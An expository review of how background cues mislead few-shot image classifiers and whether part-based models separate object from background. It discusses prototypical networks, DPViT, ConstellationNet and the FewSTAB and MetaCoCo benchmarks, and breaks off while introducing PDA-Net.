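# Background cues in few-shot image classification, and whether part-based models can separate object from background

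## Few-shot classification, object parts and background cues

Few-shot image classification means sorting images into classes that have only a few labelled examples each, usually one to five. The problem arises where photographs or labels are scarce, and researchers also use it as a standard test of how well a vision model handles new classes. With so few examples, a model can't reliably tell which features belong to the class and which are incidental. If all five photographs labelled "fox" show a fox in snow, the label could equally well refer to the snow.

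Part-based models are one proposed solution. They describe an image using a learned vocabulary of local parts, such as a beak, a wheel or a patch of fur. They are appealing because object parts might transfer from one class to another while the background is ignored. The basic method doesn't guarantee this, since a learned part could just as easily be a patch of snow. Researchers disagree about whether such models can separate an object from its background, and what they need in order to do it.

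### The few-shot task

A few-shot task is a small, self-contained classification problem. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled images of each, which together form the support set. The classifier has to sort the query set, which consists of further images from the same N classes. *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2021) follows this usual notation. A 5-way 1-shot task has five labelled images, and random guessing gets one query in five right. Researchers report average accuracy over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

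A deep network trained from scratch on five images would memorise them, so researchers first train it on base classes, which have plenty of labelled images. They then apply it to tasks built from novel classes, which do not overlap with the base classes. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2018) describes a common approach, in which the network trains on mock few-shot tasks sampled from the base classes to imitate the later tasks. Other methods train an ordinary classifier on the base classes and keep its features. Both approaches produce an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A good encoder gives images of the same class similar feature vectors, even for classes on which it never trained.

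The simplest way to get from an encoder to a classifier comes from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Write E(x) for the feature vector of image x. The prototype of a class is the average over its K support images:

c = (1/K) Σ E(xᵢ)

The classifier assigns a query image q to the class whose prototype c is nearest to the image's feature vector E(q). It measures distance as ‖E(q) − c‖², the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the vectors' components. Each prototype is the average of the feature vectors of a class's support images, so with one shot it is the feature vector of the single support image.

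Snell and colleagues also point out that this rule is a linear classifier. Expanding the square gives E(q)·E(q) − 2c·E(q) + c·c. The first term is the same for every class, so the ranking of the classes depends only on 2c·E(q) − c·c, where each number in the prototype c weights the matching number in E(q). If the fox prototype includes snow from the support images, snow in a query therefore counts as evidence for "fox", in proportion to how much snow the prototype contains.

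Four benchmarks recur in this literature, and all of them set aside a third group of classes, the validation classes, for tuning.

- miniImageNet has 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 600 images of 84 × 84 pixels in each, and researchers usually split it into 64 base, 16 validation and 20 novel classes.
- tieredImageNet, which Ren and colleagues introduced, takes 608 ImageNet classes in 34 broad categories and splits them by category (20, 6 and 8), so that a model cannot train on pipe organs and then meet electric guitars as a novel class, as happens in miniImageNet.
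- FC100, from *TADAM* (2018), has 100 classes of 600 very small images (32 × 32 pixels) and likewise keeps related classes on the same side of its split of 60, 20 and 20.
- CUB consists of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, as *Shallow Deep Learning Can Still Excel in Fine-Grained Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes it, and the usual split is 100, 50 and 50, although *Few-Shot Classification with Feature Map Reconstruction Networks* (2020) notes that there is no official list of which species go where.

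For a sense of scale, prototypical networks reached 49.4% on 5-way 1-shot tasks from miniImageNet in 2017, and 68.2% with five shots.

### Patches, parts and masks

A prototype classifier of this kind represents the whole image with one vector, which combines information about the fox and the snow. Part-based models represent smaller regions of the image. *Mitigating the Effect of Incidental Correlations on Part-based Learning* (Bhatt, Das and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPViT, the Disentangled Part-based Vision Transformer, which is a useful example because it has all the components of such a model. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector and then updates each vector using information from the others. An image of 224 × 224 pixels divides into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide.

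DPViT adds a part dictionary to this, a set of part vectors (64 in the main experiments). Each part vector has the same number of dimensions as a patch vector. The part vectors start out random and are trained like the network's other parameters. The model computes the dot product of each part vector with every patch vector, which gives a map of where that part appears in the image. Bhatt and colleagues call this a distance map, although a large value indicates a match. The network then combines the maps with its ordinary patch features to form the image's feature vector, and prototype classification proceeds as before.

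Some part-based methods use labels or boxes for the parts, but DPViT and its closest relatives discover them from the images without such annotations, so what a part vector responds to depends on the data and the training objective. A part is disentangled if it responds to only the object or only the background, and entangled if it responds to both. The line between object and background is less clear than these definitions suggest, because the traits by which people represent a bird, as listed by Bhatt and colleagues, include its habitat, which is background, as well as its morphology and colour.

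A mask marks each pixel of an image as foreground, meaning the labelled object, or background, meaning everything else. It doesn't name the class, so the masks of a fox and a laptop are both only silhouettes. Bhatt and colleagues produce their masks with an existing foreground extractor, a program that estimates where the object is. They need masks only while the model trains on base classes, and the images of novel classes have none.

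### Spurious correlations, incidental correlations and shortcuts

In *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) call the correlation between a class and an attribute spurious when the attribute is not essential to the class and accompanies it in only some images. Their formal definition requires only that at least one image of the class contains the attribute and at least one does not. Tree branches meet both conditions for the class "bird", but so can tails, because a bird that faces the camera may show no tail. Yet Zheng and colleagues count the tail among the features a bird classifier ought to use. The formal conditions therefore don't rule out essential attributes, and deciding which attributes are essential requires a judgement about the class that can't be made by counting images.

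In the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. Its running example is a classifier that distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds. If the aim is to classify birds by their own characteristics, water is a spurious cue, because a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird. If the aim were to classify by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be spurious. The strength of the correlation does not matter in this account, so a cue can accompany every image of a class and still be spurious. Such a cue would not count as spurious under the two formal conditions of Zheng and colleagues.

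A spurious correlation is a property of the data. It becomes a shortcut when a model's decision rule relies on it, and such a rule fails on images where the correlation is absent. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water, from those introduced during data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears on all the waterbird pictures and no others.

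Bhatt and colleagues prefer the term "incidental correlations" because they see a background as context that helps with a decision, not as spurious in itself. They attribute the problem to imbalance, when particular backgrounds dominate the training images. Their example is a laptop, a charger and an iPod on a table. Without context, a model may fail to recognise these objects, but a model trained mostly on images of such objects on tables may respond to the table and neglect the objects. The term adapts "incidental endogeneity" from statistics, which *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) uses for correlations that are genuine but unintended, as opposed to spurious ones.

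This disagreement is partly about terminology. The correlation between waterbirds and water is real, so it could be called "incidental", but the survey classes it as spurious. The substantive disagreement is over whether a classifier should discard the background or keep it and give it less weight.

### How the background gets in

Background can mislead a few-shot classifier through the encoder or through the support set, and these two problems require different remedies.

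The encoder learns background cues while it trains on the base classes. Birds usually stand on branches and shells often lie on beaches (examples from Luo and colleagues), so an encoder that detects branches and sand will do well at telling birds from shells. This usually helps in ordinary classification, where the test images come from the same classes. In few-shot classification, the novel classes bring new objects, backgrounds and combinations of the two, so the old associations no longer hold. An encoder that relied on branches and sand during training may also have learned less about the objects themselves. Luo and colleagues found that cropping the background out of the test images raised accuracy in every condition they tried.

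The support set can mislead a classifier even if training went well. Zheng and colleagues start from a case where the only support image of a bird shows it on a tree branch. Nothing in that image marks the bird rather than the branch as the thing to learn, and a classifier that learns the branch will fail on birds in a grass field. They also describe a harder case with several classes. If the support images show blue vases and green bowls, a green vase is especially likely to be classified as a bowl, because it lacks the color associated with its own class and has the color associated with the other. Their benchmark consists of tasks that follow this pattern. The same problem occurs in audio. On the few-shot tasks of *SpurAudio* (2026), accuracy falls further the more often the queries of one class share a background with the support recordings of another.

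### A worked example with foxes and wolves

A toy encoder that outputs only four numbers, one each for fox, wolf, snow and grass, shows how the two routes combine. An animal's number is f if the animal is present, a background's number is w if the background is present, and the number for anything absent is zero. So f is how strongly the encoder registers the animal, and w is how strongly it registers the background. Foxes usually appear on snow and wolves on grass.

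In a 2-way 1-shot task with one fox on snow and one wolf on grass, the prototypes are (f, 0, w, 0) for fox and (0, f, 0, w) for wolf. A query image of a fox on grass has the vector (f, 0, 0, w). It differs from the fox prototype only in the two background numbers, at a squared distance of 2w², and from the wolf prototype only in the two animal numbers, at a squared distance of 2f². The classifier therefore labels the query "wolf" whenever w exceeds f.

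With five shots, let four images of each class show its usual background and one show the other background. Averaging gives (f, 0, 0.8w, 0.2w) for fox and (0, f, 0.2w, 0.8w) for wolf. The fox on grass now lies at 2 × (0.8w)² = 1.28w² from the fox prototype and at 2f² + 2 × (0.2w)² = 2f² + 0.08w² from the wolf prototype. The error needs 1.2w² to exceed 2f², which means w above about 1.29f. With f = 1 and w = 1.2, an encoder that registers scenery somewhat more strongly than animals, the two cases come out differently:

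| Support images per class | Squared distance to fox | Squared distance to wolf | Answer for a fox on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, on the usual background | 2.88 | 2.00 | wolf (wrong) |
| Five, four of them on the usual background | 1.84 | 2.12 | fox (right) |

The one odd image in each class prevents the error. If all five foxes had stood on snow and all five wolves on grass, the prototypes would be the same as in the one-shot task, and the error would return. More generally, if a share p of each class's support images (more than half) has the usual background, the classifier gets the fox on grass wrong when w exceeds f/√(2p − 1). That threshold is f when p is 1, about 1.29f when p is 0.8 and about 2.24f when p is 0.6. With an even split, no value of w causes the error. The error therefore depends on both the ratio of w to f, which is set by training on the base classes, and p, which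 is set by the draw of the support images.

The classifier labels a fox on snow correctly in all of these cases, however large w is, so it would score well on a test in which most foxes stand on snow. Zheng and colleagues criticize standard benchmarks for this problem, because they sample support and query images at random and so reproduce whatever correlations most of the images share.

In the toy encoder, background information can be removed by deleting the last two numbers. Real feature vectors have no entries reserved for the background. A part dictionary is attractive because it might create some, but a part that responds to both fox and snow doesn't help, because deleting it would also remove information about the fox.

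### Four views on what to do

Researchers disagree about how to handle background cues. Some hold that a dictionary of parts shared across many classes is enough to pick out the object. Bhatt and colleagues argue that parts will include background unless the model is trained with masks that mark the object's pixels. Luo and colleagues do not use parts and try to locate the object first, by searching for what the images of a class have in common. Others consider background worth keeping as context and try only to limit its influence.

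## How much background cues cost few-shot classifiers

The value of any remedy depends on how much the background lowers accuracy. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers estimated this loss either by cutting out the background or by choosing images whose backgrounds would mislead the classifier. Most of their figures come from ResNet-12, a small twelve-layer convolutional network, trained from scratch on 84 × 84 pixel images, so they may not carry over to the large pretrained encoders in use today.

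### Cropping images to the object

Luo and colleagues took 100 random images from each of 27 base classes of miniImageNet and 40 from each of its 20 novel classes, and cropped each image by hand to the smallest rectangle that contained the object. This gave them an original and a cropped version of 2,700 training images and 800 test images. They trained encoders on the originals, on the crops, or on a mixture in which each image had an equal chance of appearing in either version, which they call fusion sampling. They tested every encoder on both versions of the test images.

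Luo and colleagues trained some encoders as cosine classifiers and others as prototypical networks. A cosine classifier learns to sort all the base classes at once, scoring an image by the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between its feature vector and a learned vector for each class. Prototypical networks train on mock few-shot tasks. At test time, Luo and colleagues used prototypes for both, and assigned each query to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity rather than the smallest squared distance.

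The table gives their accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals of at most 0.4 points either way.

| Training images | Cosine classifier, tested on originals | Cosine classifier, tested on crops | Prototypical networks, tested on originals | Prototypical networks, tested on crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 62.73 | 66.75 | 52.74 | 56.75 |
| Crops | 60.85 | 68.65 | 53.25 | 61.16 |
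| Mixed | 62.91 | 68.98 | 59.23 | 64.96 |

The table is relevant to both ways background can mislead a classifier. Cropping the test images removes the background from the support set and the queries. Cropping the training images gives the encoder less chance to learn background cues from the base classes.

For encoders trained on the original images, cropping the test images added 4.0 points with either method. The gains on one-shot tasks were similar, from 45.29% to 49.03% for the cosine classifier and from 40.57% to 44.24% for prototypical networks. More training data didn't remove the effect. When a cosine classifier was trained on all 600 images from each of the 64 base classes, cropping still raised its accuracy from 80.22% to 82.86% with five shots and from 62.67% to 66.69% with one.

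Cropping the training images helped as long as the test images were cropped too. On cropped test images, encoders trained on crops beat those trained on originals by 1.9 points for the cosine classifier and 4.4 for prototypical networks. Luo and colleagues infer that an encoder trained on full scenes uses the background as a shortcut and uses too little information from the object.

On the original test images this advantage mostly disappears, and the cosine classifier does 1.9 points worse after training on crops. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to domain shift, a mismatch between training and test images, because an encoder trained on crops has had no exposure to complex backgrounds. The opposite mismatch is milder because they also train on random pieces of the images, as is usual, which gives an encoder trained on originals some exposure to close-ups. They describe training on originals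 as slightly better for full scenes in general, but in their own results with five shots, prototypical networks did half a point better on originals after training on crops.

In Luo and colleagues' breakdown by class, training the cosine classifier on crops lowered accuracy on original test images by 12.0 points for malamutes, 10.3 for golden retrievers and 9.7 for dalmatians, while trifles and theatre curtains gained between 3 and 4. They point out that the worst-affected classes have objects that take up little of the frame, and an encoder trained only on objects that fill the frame may fail on small ones. Ants, which lost 5.5 points, fit this explanation well because their photographs are mostly background. The dogs fit it less well, since malamutes lost 5.7 points and dalmatians 3.9 even on cropped test images, where every object fills the frame. Training on crops must therefore have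 harmed the recognition of dogs in some other way too.

With mixed training, the cosine classifier did about as well on each kind of test image as it had with the better of the two unmixed training sets. Mixing helped prototypical networks much more. They gained 6.5 points on originals over training on originals alone, and 3.8 points on crops over training on crops alone. Less reliance on background can't explain all of this, because including images with background in training improved accuracy even on crops, which have hardly any. Overfitting is a likelier cause. With either unmixed set, the training error of prototypical networks fell to zero within ten epochs (passes through the training schedule) while the validation error stayed high, and mixing slowed this down. Luo and colleagues speculate that a moderate amount of background acts as useful noise. With only 2,700 images to train on,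 having two versions of each may also have helped simply by adding data.

### What else a tight crop changes

A tight crop removes most of the background, but it also enlarges the object and centres it. If a dog takes up half the width and half the height of a photograph, cropping and resizing makes it cover four times as many pixels and puts it in the same place as every other cropped dog. Either change could make the feature vectors of two dogs more alike, regardless of their original backgrounds.

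The table suggests that something like this is happening. Cropping the test images helped encoders trained on crops the most, by 7.8 points for the cosine classifier and 7.9 for prototypical networks, compared with 4.0 for encoders trained on originals. If the gain measured how much an encoder had learned to rely on background, encoders trained on crops should have gained the least, because they had little background to learn from. They may have done badly on full scenes because the objects were small and off-centre, or because they had never learned to ignore clutter, and the results are consistent with either explanation. The benefit of training on crops is also hard to interpret, because those encoders were trained on objects whose size and position match those in the cropped test images.

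Luo and colleagues also took seven random crops of each test image and averaged the feature vectors, without trying to find the object. For the cosine classifier trained on all 64 base classes, this raised five-shot accuracy from 80.22% to 82.74%, almost as much as cropping by hand. With one shot, it gave less than half the gain of hand cropping (64.41% against 66.69% accuracy). The random crops don't seem to work mainly by removing background, because they also help when little background is left. On hand-cropped images, averaging seven crops raised the accuracy of an encoder from COSOC, their method for locating objects automatically, from 86.20% to 87.43%. The way a method frames and averages an image can therefore change accuracy by two or three points, so comparisons between methods need to hold it constant.

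A cleaner experiment would keep the object at its original size and position and change only what surrounds it, as the ImageNet-9 test set does for ordinary classifiers, but Luo and colleagues did not run one. They contrast their result with earlier findings that background helps ordinary classification, and conclude that the gap between base and novel classes turns a useful cue into a harmful one. But the earlier experiments changed the background while theirs also changed the object's size, so the results aren't directly comparable. Their rectangular crops also leave some background in the corners, which would make the harm from background look smaller than it is. The 4 points are a fair estimate of what a perfect object detector would add on these data, but they don't isolate the effect of background.

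### FewSTAB: tasks with misleading cues

Zheng and colleagues left the images whole and controlled which ones appeared together. Their benchmark is called FewSTAB, for Few-Shot Tasks with Attribute Biases, and it builds tasks out of the novel classes of existing datasets. The procedure for a five-way task runs as follows:

1. A vision-language model, which can describe images in words, captions every test image. A program extracts the nouns and adjectives from the caption, such as "green", "table" or "wooden", and records them as the image's attributes.
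2. The program draws five classes at random. For each class it also draws one attribute that some of the class's images have and others lack.
3. It fills the support set with images that have their own class's attribute and none of the attributes drawn for the other four classes.
4. As candidate queries it takes images that lack their own class's attribute but have one drawn for another class.
5. It gives each candidate a score by adding up, over all the image's remaining attributes, the share of candidates that have the same attribute. The images with the lowest scores become the queries, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by means of some other common cue.

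When a class has too few suitable queries, the program uses any images that lack the class's attribute. If there are still too few, it starts again with new classes.

With foxes and wolves, for example, every fox in the support set stands on snow and every wolf on grass, while the queries show foxes on grass and wolves on snow. Extra support images don't help, because they all have the same pairing of animal and background.

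Zheng and colleagues score a classifier by its worst class. In each task, they compute accuracy separately for each of the five classes and keep the lowest, then average these lowest accuracies over 3,000 tasks. The resulting scores look low next to ordinary accuracies because the lowest of five class accuracies is usually below their average. With 15 queries per class, random guessing would score about 9% on this measure, compared with 20% on ordinary accuracy.

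They tested ten methods on random tasks and on FewSTAB tasks. The table shows five-shot worst-class accuracy in per cent, with random tasks first.

| Method | How it handles a new task | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | retrains only the last layer | 25.4 → 14.8 | 30.6 → 13.7 | 45.5 → 31.6 |
| LEO | adjusts a compressed form of its parameters | 41.3 → 26.3 | 57.2 → 29.5 | 59.8 → 46.6 |
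| BOIL | retrains the encoder but not the last layer | 15.2 → 13.1 | 18.6 → 14.9 | 21.3 → 19.2 |
| Prototypical networks | finds the nearest prototype | 52.0 → 32.1 | 62.5 → 31.0 | 75.7 → 60.1 |
| DN4 | compares local features | 42.7 → 27.6 | 40.6 → 16.1 | 73.6 → 59.3 |
| R2D2 | fits a ridge regression | 50.8 → 35.4 | 61.1 → 31.1 | 75.2 → 58.7 |
| CAN | reweights features by comparing class and query | 54.2 → 36.4 | 64.2 → 31.2 | 61.6 → 41.3 |
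| RENet | compares patterns within and between images | 56.5 → 36.2 | 63.5 → 30.3 | 71.8 → 52.9 |
| Baseline++ | retrains the last layer with cosine distance | 44.9 → 29.5 | 59.1 → 30.0 | 29.8 → 16.9 |
| RFS | fits a logistic regression | 55.7 → 36.9 | 62.7 → 31.2 | 74.3 → 55.0 |
| Average of the ten | | 43.9 → 28.8 | 52.0 → 25.9 | 58.9 → 44.1 |

Every method does worse on FewSTAB tasks on every dataset. The average drop is 15.1 points on miniImageNet, 26.1 on tieredImageNet and 14.7 on CUB. DN4, which classifies by local features as part-based models do, drops about as much as the average method. Zheng and colleagues also tested three newer methods on miniImageNet (UniSiam, PsCo and BECLR), which dropped between 16 and 18 points with the same captioning model.

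BOIL has by far the smallest drops, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because its worst-class accuracy has little room to fall. On random five-shot tasks from miniImageNet, its average accuracy is 72.8%, close to that of prototypical networks, but its worst-class accuracy is only 15.2%. It fails badly on one class in most of these tasks, even though they contain no deliberately misleading cues.

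With one shot, the drops average 7.2, 12.3 and 9.3 points on the three datasets, and they are larger with five. Zheng and colleagues conclude that tasks with more shots test for spurious correlations to a higher degree, which is plausible because five images that share an attribute are a stronger hint than one. But accuracy on random tasks is also much higher with five shots, and the drop as a share of that accuracy hardly changes: 32% with one shot and 34% with five on miniImageNet, 44% and 50% on tieredImageNet, and 26% and 25% on CUB.

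#### Where the drop comes from

Zheng and colleagues also built tasks with some of the steps left out, which helps show what causes the drop. On miniImageNet, worst-class accuracy fell by 5.1 points when the queries only lacked their own class's attribute. It fell by 13.3 points when they also had an attribute of another class, and by the full 15.1 when the queries were also chosen to have the fewest other common attributes. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets.

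The toy encoder with foxes and wolves suggests why the conflicting cue accounts for most of the lost accuracy. Suppose the query is a fox on sand, and the vectors have a fifth number that equals s when there is sand. The squared distance from the query is w² + s² to the fox prototype and 2f² + w² + s² to the wolf prototype, so the fox prototype is nearer however strongly the encoder registers the background. In the toy model, a missing cue alone therefore never causes an error, which requires a background that favours the wrong class.

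Zheng and colleagues also kept their rules for choosing queries but drew the support images at random, so that nothing deliberately tied an attribute to a class. They present the result as evidence that their way of choosing support images makes the benchmark more effective, but it also works as a control. Worst-class accuracy still fell by 6.7 points on miniImageNet, 15.8 on tieredImageNet and 7.9 on CUB, around half of the full drop. Some of this could come from correlations already in the datasets, which random support images reproduce. The rest probably comes from queries that are hard for other reasons, because images with few of the usual attributes of their class are often unusual pictures of it. The correlation that FewSTAB adds to the support set accounts for the other 8, 10 and 7 points, roughly, of the full drop.

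#### How many of the attributes are backgrounds

Captions from ViT-GPT2, the main captioning model, yielded 1,111 different attributes for miniImageNet, 2,532 for tieredImageNet and 159 for CUB. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many describe backgrounds. Their examples include water, sand and rocks, but also colours, materials, people and other objects. In one task from tieredImageNet, the support image of a malamute has a rocky background, and most of the malamute queries contain a bike, which is the attribute drawn for the class "valley". A bike counts as background if the term covers every pixel outside the labelled object, but not if it means only scenery. The colour of a vase isn't background under either definition. FewSTAB thus measures how much misleading cues of all kinds hurt performance, and the published figures don't show how much of that effect is due to background.

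The attributes are also noisy. Zheng and colleagues repeated the work with a second captioning model, BLIP, and treated each model's words as the correct answer for the other. On miniImageNet, ViT-GPT2 found only 34% of the attributes that BLIP listed for an image, and BLIP found 31% of those that ViT-GPT2 listed. Agreement was better on CUB (70% and 59%), where every picture shows a bird. Because of such errors, one task has a cup in the support image of eggnog and also in some of the eggnog queries, which are supposed to lack it. On CUB, BLIP also listed more bird parts. It didn't mention them in every caption, so FewSTAB treated them as spurious, which made the tasks easier. Prototypical networks reached 64.7% with BLIP's attributes and 60.1% with ViT-GPT2's.

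Zheng and colleagues defend the benchmark by pointing out that the ten methods rank almost identically whichever of the two captioning models is used, with rank correlations between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 means the same order. This is weaker support than it seems, because the ranking on FewSTAB tasks is also close to the ranking on random tasks, with correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. If the order barely changes when planted cues are added to the tasks, we should expect it to barely change with the captioning model. FewSTAB gives better evidence that all ten methods are vulnerable than it does about which is least vulnerable.

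### MetaCoCo: photographs sorted by context

For *MetaCoCo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected a new dataset and had people check the contexts. It has 175,637 images of 100 classes of everyday objects and animals in 155 contexts. The contexts are nouns and adjectives that often accompany the classes, such as "autumn", "snow" and "rock". They entered combinations like "dog on grass" into image search engines, downloaded about a million results and spent about 2,500 hours removing the unsuitable ones. They kept an image only if two annotators agreed on it. The 64 classes with the most images are the base classes, the next 20 are the novel classes and the last 16 are for validation.

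Most methods score poorly on it. Prototypical networks with ResNet-12 reach 42.7% with one shot and 59.5% with five. Zheng and colleagues measured 57.6% and 74.5% for the same method and network on miniImageNet, both about 15 points higher. The highest scores in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, 60.2% and 72.4%, came from PUTM, which processes all of a task's queries together before classifying any of them. Deeper networks did not reliably help. On five-shot tasks, prototypical networks scored 57.8% with the 18-layer ResNet-18, lower than with ResNet-12. Most methods designed for cross-domain problems, in which the novel classes come from a different kind of image than the base classes, did not reliably help either.

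Zhang and colleagues also conclude that self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels, doesn't suit this problem. When they added a self-supervised task, recognising how far an image has been rotated, the one-shot accuracy of prototypical networks fell from 43.1% to 40.7%. But in their own tests, two purely self-supervised methods, MoCo and SimCLR, reached 70.7% and 71.2% with five shots. These were among the best scores in the comparison, though both methods had the advantage of a larger network, ResNet-50.

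The low scores are Zhang and colleagues' main evidence that spurious correlations do harm, but the scores alone don't establish this. MetaCoCo differs from miniImageNet in its classes, how its images were found and how varied the images of each class are, and any of these differences could make it harder. Dogs pictured in 20 settings are harder to classify than dogs pictured in three, even if no setting is more common for dogs than for cats.

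A more direct test holds the classes fixed and changes only the contexts. Zhang and colleagues also ran this test, comparing tasks in which the support and query images share their contexts with tasks in which the contexts differ. Accuracy was higher when the contexts matched, as expected if the classifiers use them. In *SpurAudio*, the audio counterpart from 2026, prototypical networks with ResNet-12 fell from 79.3% to 68.9% on five-shot tasks when the queries' background sounds no longer matched those of the support recordings. For images, MetaCoCo counts a task as mismatched whenever the query's context differs from those of the support images, even if it doesn't match the context of another class in the task. Such a match was the more damaging condition in FewSTAB, so MetaCoCo's test may understate how badly a context can mislead.

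#### A remedy tested on both benchmarks

Both benchmarks include interventional few-shot learning (IFSL), a 2020 method that applies a causal adjustment to existing classifiers to counter spurious correlations. Zheng and colleagues added it to the same four methods as Zhang and colleagues. The table shows the change in worst-class accuracy on FewSTAB tasks from miniImageNet and in average accuracy on MetaCoCo, both in percentage points.

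| Method with IFSL added | FewSTAB, 1 shot | FewSTAB, 5 shots | MetaCoCo, 1 shot | MetaCoCo, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | −1.2 | +1.1 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Matching networks | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| SIB | −3.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| MTL | +2.9 | +3.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Zheng and colleagues judge the method effective overall, with exceptions such as SIB, but Zhang and colleagues find no benefit. The only gains clearly above one point are those of MTL on FewSTAB, and they don't recur on MetaCoCo. The disagreement could have several causes, since the benchmarks use different images and measures, but success on only one of them doesn't establish that a remedy deals with spurious correlations in general.

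#### What the CLIP score measures

Zhang and colleagues propose a score to show that MetaCoCo contains more spurious correlation than other datasets. The score uses CLIP, a model trained to give an image and a matching text similar vectors. It is the cosine similarity between the vectors of each image and its class name, averaged over the dataset. They reason that the context in an image weakens the link between the image and its label, so a low score indicates a strong spurious correlation. MetaCoCo has the lowest score of the 18 datasets they compare, at 0.142, compared with 0.211 for miniImageNet and 0.266 for CUB.

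The score measures how well a class name describes a typical image, according to CLIP. It can be low for many reasons, including a small object, a cluttered scene or an awkward class name. Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of car models, has the second-lowest score in the comparison (0.164). Quick Draw has the third-lowest (0.168), even though it consists of line drawings on an empty page, with no background that could correlate with the class.

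A more basic objection is that the score is computed separately for each image, whereas a correlation between class and context depends on how the two combine across the whole dataset. In a set of 100 dog photographs and 100 cat photographs, half of each on snow and half on grass, the context gives no information about the class. Removing the dogs on grass and the cats on snow makes the context a perfect predictor of the class. If every photograph has a similarity of 0.2 to its class name, the average is 0.2 in both cases.

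Zhang and colleagues also compute the similarity between each image and the name of its context. In MetaCoCo, this score is slightly higher overall than the similarity to the class name, which they take as a further sign of substantial spurious correlation. It has the same defect, since a high similarity to the word "snow" shows only that snow is easy to see. A better measure would be how accurately the context alone predicts the class, which one could compute from the class and context labels that MetaCoCo gives every image.

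## The view that shared parts pick out the object unaided

Several research groups in 2020 and 2021 expected part-based methods to make the object stand out without anyone having to mark where it is.

### Why parts might be enough

In *DeepEMD*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) point out that it is hard to produce a good vector for a class on which the encoder never trained, but that objects in such a class often share parts with the base classes. Their example is the wheel. An encoder that has learned to represent wheels from cars and buses already has a useful feature for a new kind of vehicle.

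Repetition should also favour the object, because foxes have similar ears and tails wherever they stand, while the scenery changes from one photograph to the next. To see how much this could help, suppose the toy encoder from the fox and wolf example had a separate number for every kind of background. Suppose also that the K support images of foxes have K different backgrounds, and so do those of wolves. The fox prototype then keeps the full value f for "fox", but only w/K for each background. Take a query fox whose background appears in one of the wolf images and in none of the fox images. Its squared distance is w²(1 + 1/K) to the fox prototype and 2f² + w²(1 − 1/K) to the wolf prototype, so the classifier gets it wrong only if w exceeds f√K. With five shots, the encoder would have to register the background 2.24 times as strongly as the animal. With one shot, nothing is repeated and the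 threshold is only f.

Comparing patches directly could help separate the object from the background. If a query image and a support image both show a fox but in different scenery, a method that gives more weight to well-matched patches will mostly compare the foxes.

### ConstellationNet: a dictionary from clustering

The idea of recognising objects by their parts is older than deep learning. Constellation models, from around 2000, grouped local image features into parts and modelled how the parts were arranged. In *Attentional Constellation Nets for Few-Shot Learning*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe these models as expressive but uncompetitive on modern datasets, and rebuild them inside a convolutional network called ConstellationNet.

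A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of vectors, one for each position. After some of its layers, ConstellationNet compares every vector u in the grid with 64 cluster centres, which serve as its part dictionary. The squared distance to centre v_k is d_k = ‖u − v_k‖², and u belongs to that centre to the degree

m_k = exp(−βd_k) / Σⱼ exp(−βdⱼ)

where a high β (100 in the experiments) gives most of the membership to the nearest centre. During training, each centre moves towards the weighted average of the vectors that belong to it, in smaller and smaller steps as it accumulates them. At test time the centres stay fixed.

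The 64 distances at each position form a map of where the parts occur. A self-attention layer processes this map together with a code for each position, updating each position using information from all the others. This lets the network use the layout of the parts. The network joins the result to its ordinary features and classifies images by their cosine similarity to prototypes.

The centres thus follow whatever local features are most frequent. The classification loss on the base classes trains the convolutional and attention layers, and affects the centres only by changing the features they summarise. The network could learn to give background parts less weight in the attention layer, or in the layer that merges the two sets of features, but training favours this only where it lowers the classification loss.

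Xu and colleagues tested the components separately on one-shot tasks from miniImageNet, with ResNet-12 and with Conv-4, a smaller network of four convolutional layers.

| Version | Conv-4 | ResNet-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 50.6 | 60.8 |
| With clustering only | 53.3 | 62.2 |
| With attention only | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| With a learned layer in place of clustering, plus attention | 55.5 | 61.5 |
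| With clustering and attention | 57.0 | 63.4 |

Clustering adds only 1.1 and 0.6 points to a network that already has attention. The number of clusters also matters little in the deeper network, ResNet-12. When Xu and colleagues trained it on 30 classes from FC100, changing the number of clusters from 8 to 128 moved one-shot accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The smaller network benefited more from having many clusters.

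The visual evidence shows that some parts carry over between classes. One centre responds to the legs of people, dogs and other animals, and another to both birds' heads and beetles, which share a pattern of dark dots. Xu and colleagues also show that the attention heads together cover the whole object. But they started these attention maps from the middle of the object. A map that started from a patch of snow might cover the snow equally well, so the pictures do not show that the network gives background less weight. The clustering module has remained in use, and *Shallow Deep Learning Can Still Excel in Fine-Grained Few-Shot Learning* revisits it for classes that differ only in small details.

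### PDA-Net: parts from unlabelled images

Chen, Si and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning with Part Discovery and Augmentation from Unlabeled Images*, try more directly to exclude background. Their method, PDA-Net, trains its encoder on the base-class images without using their labels. It treats small crops as "parts" and has no fixed dictionary.

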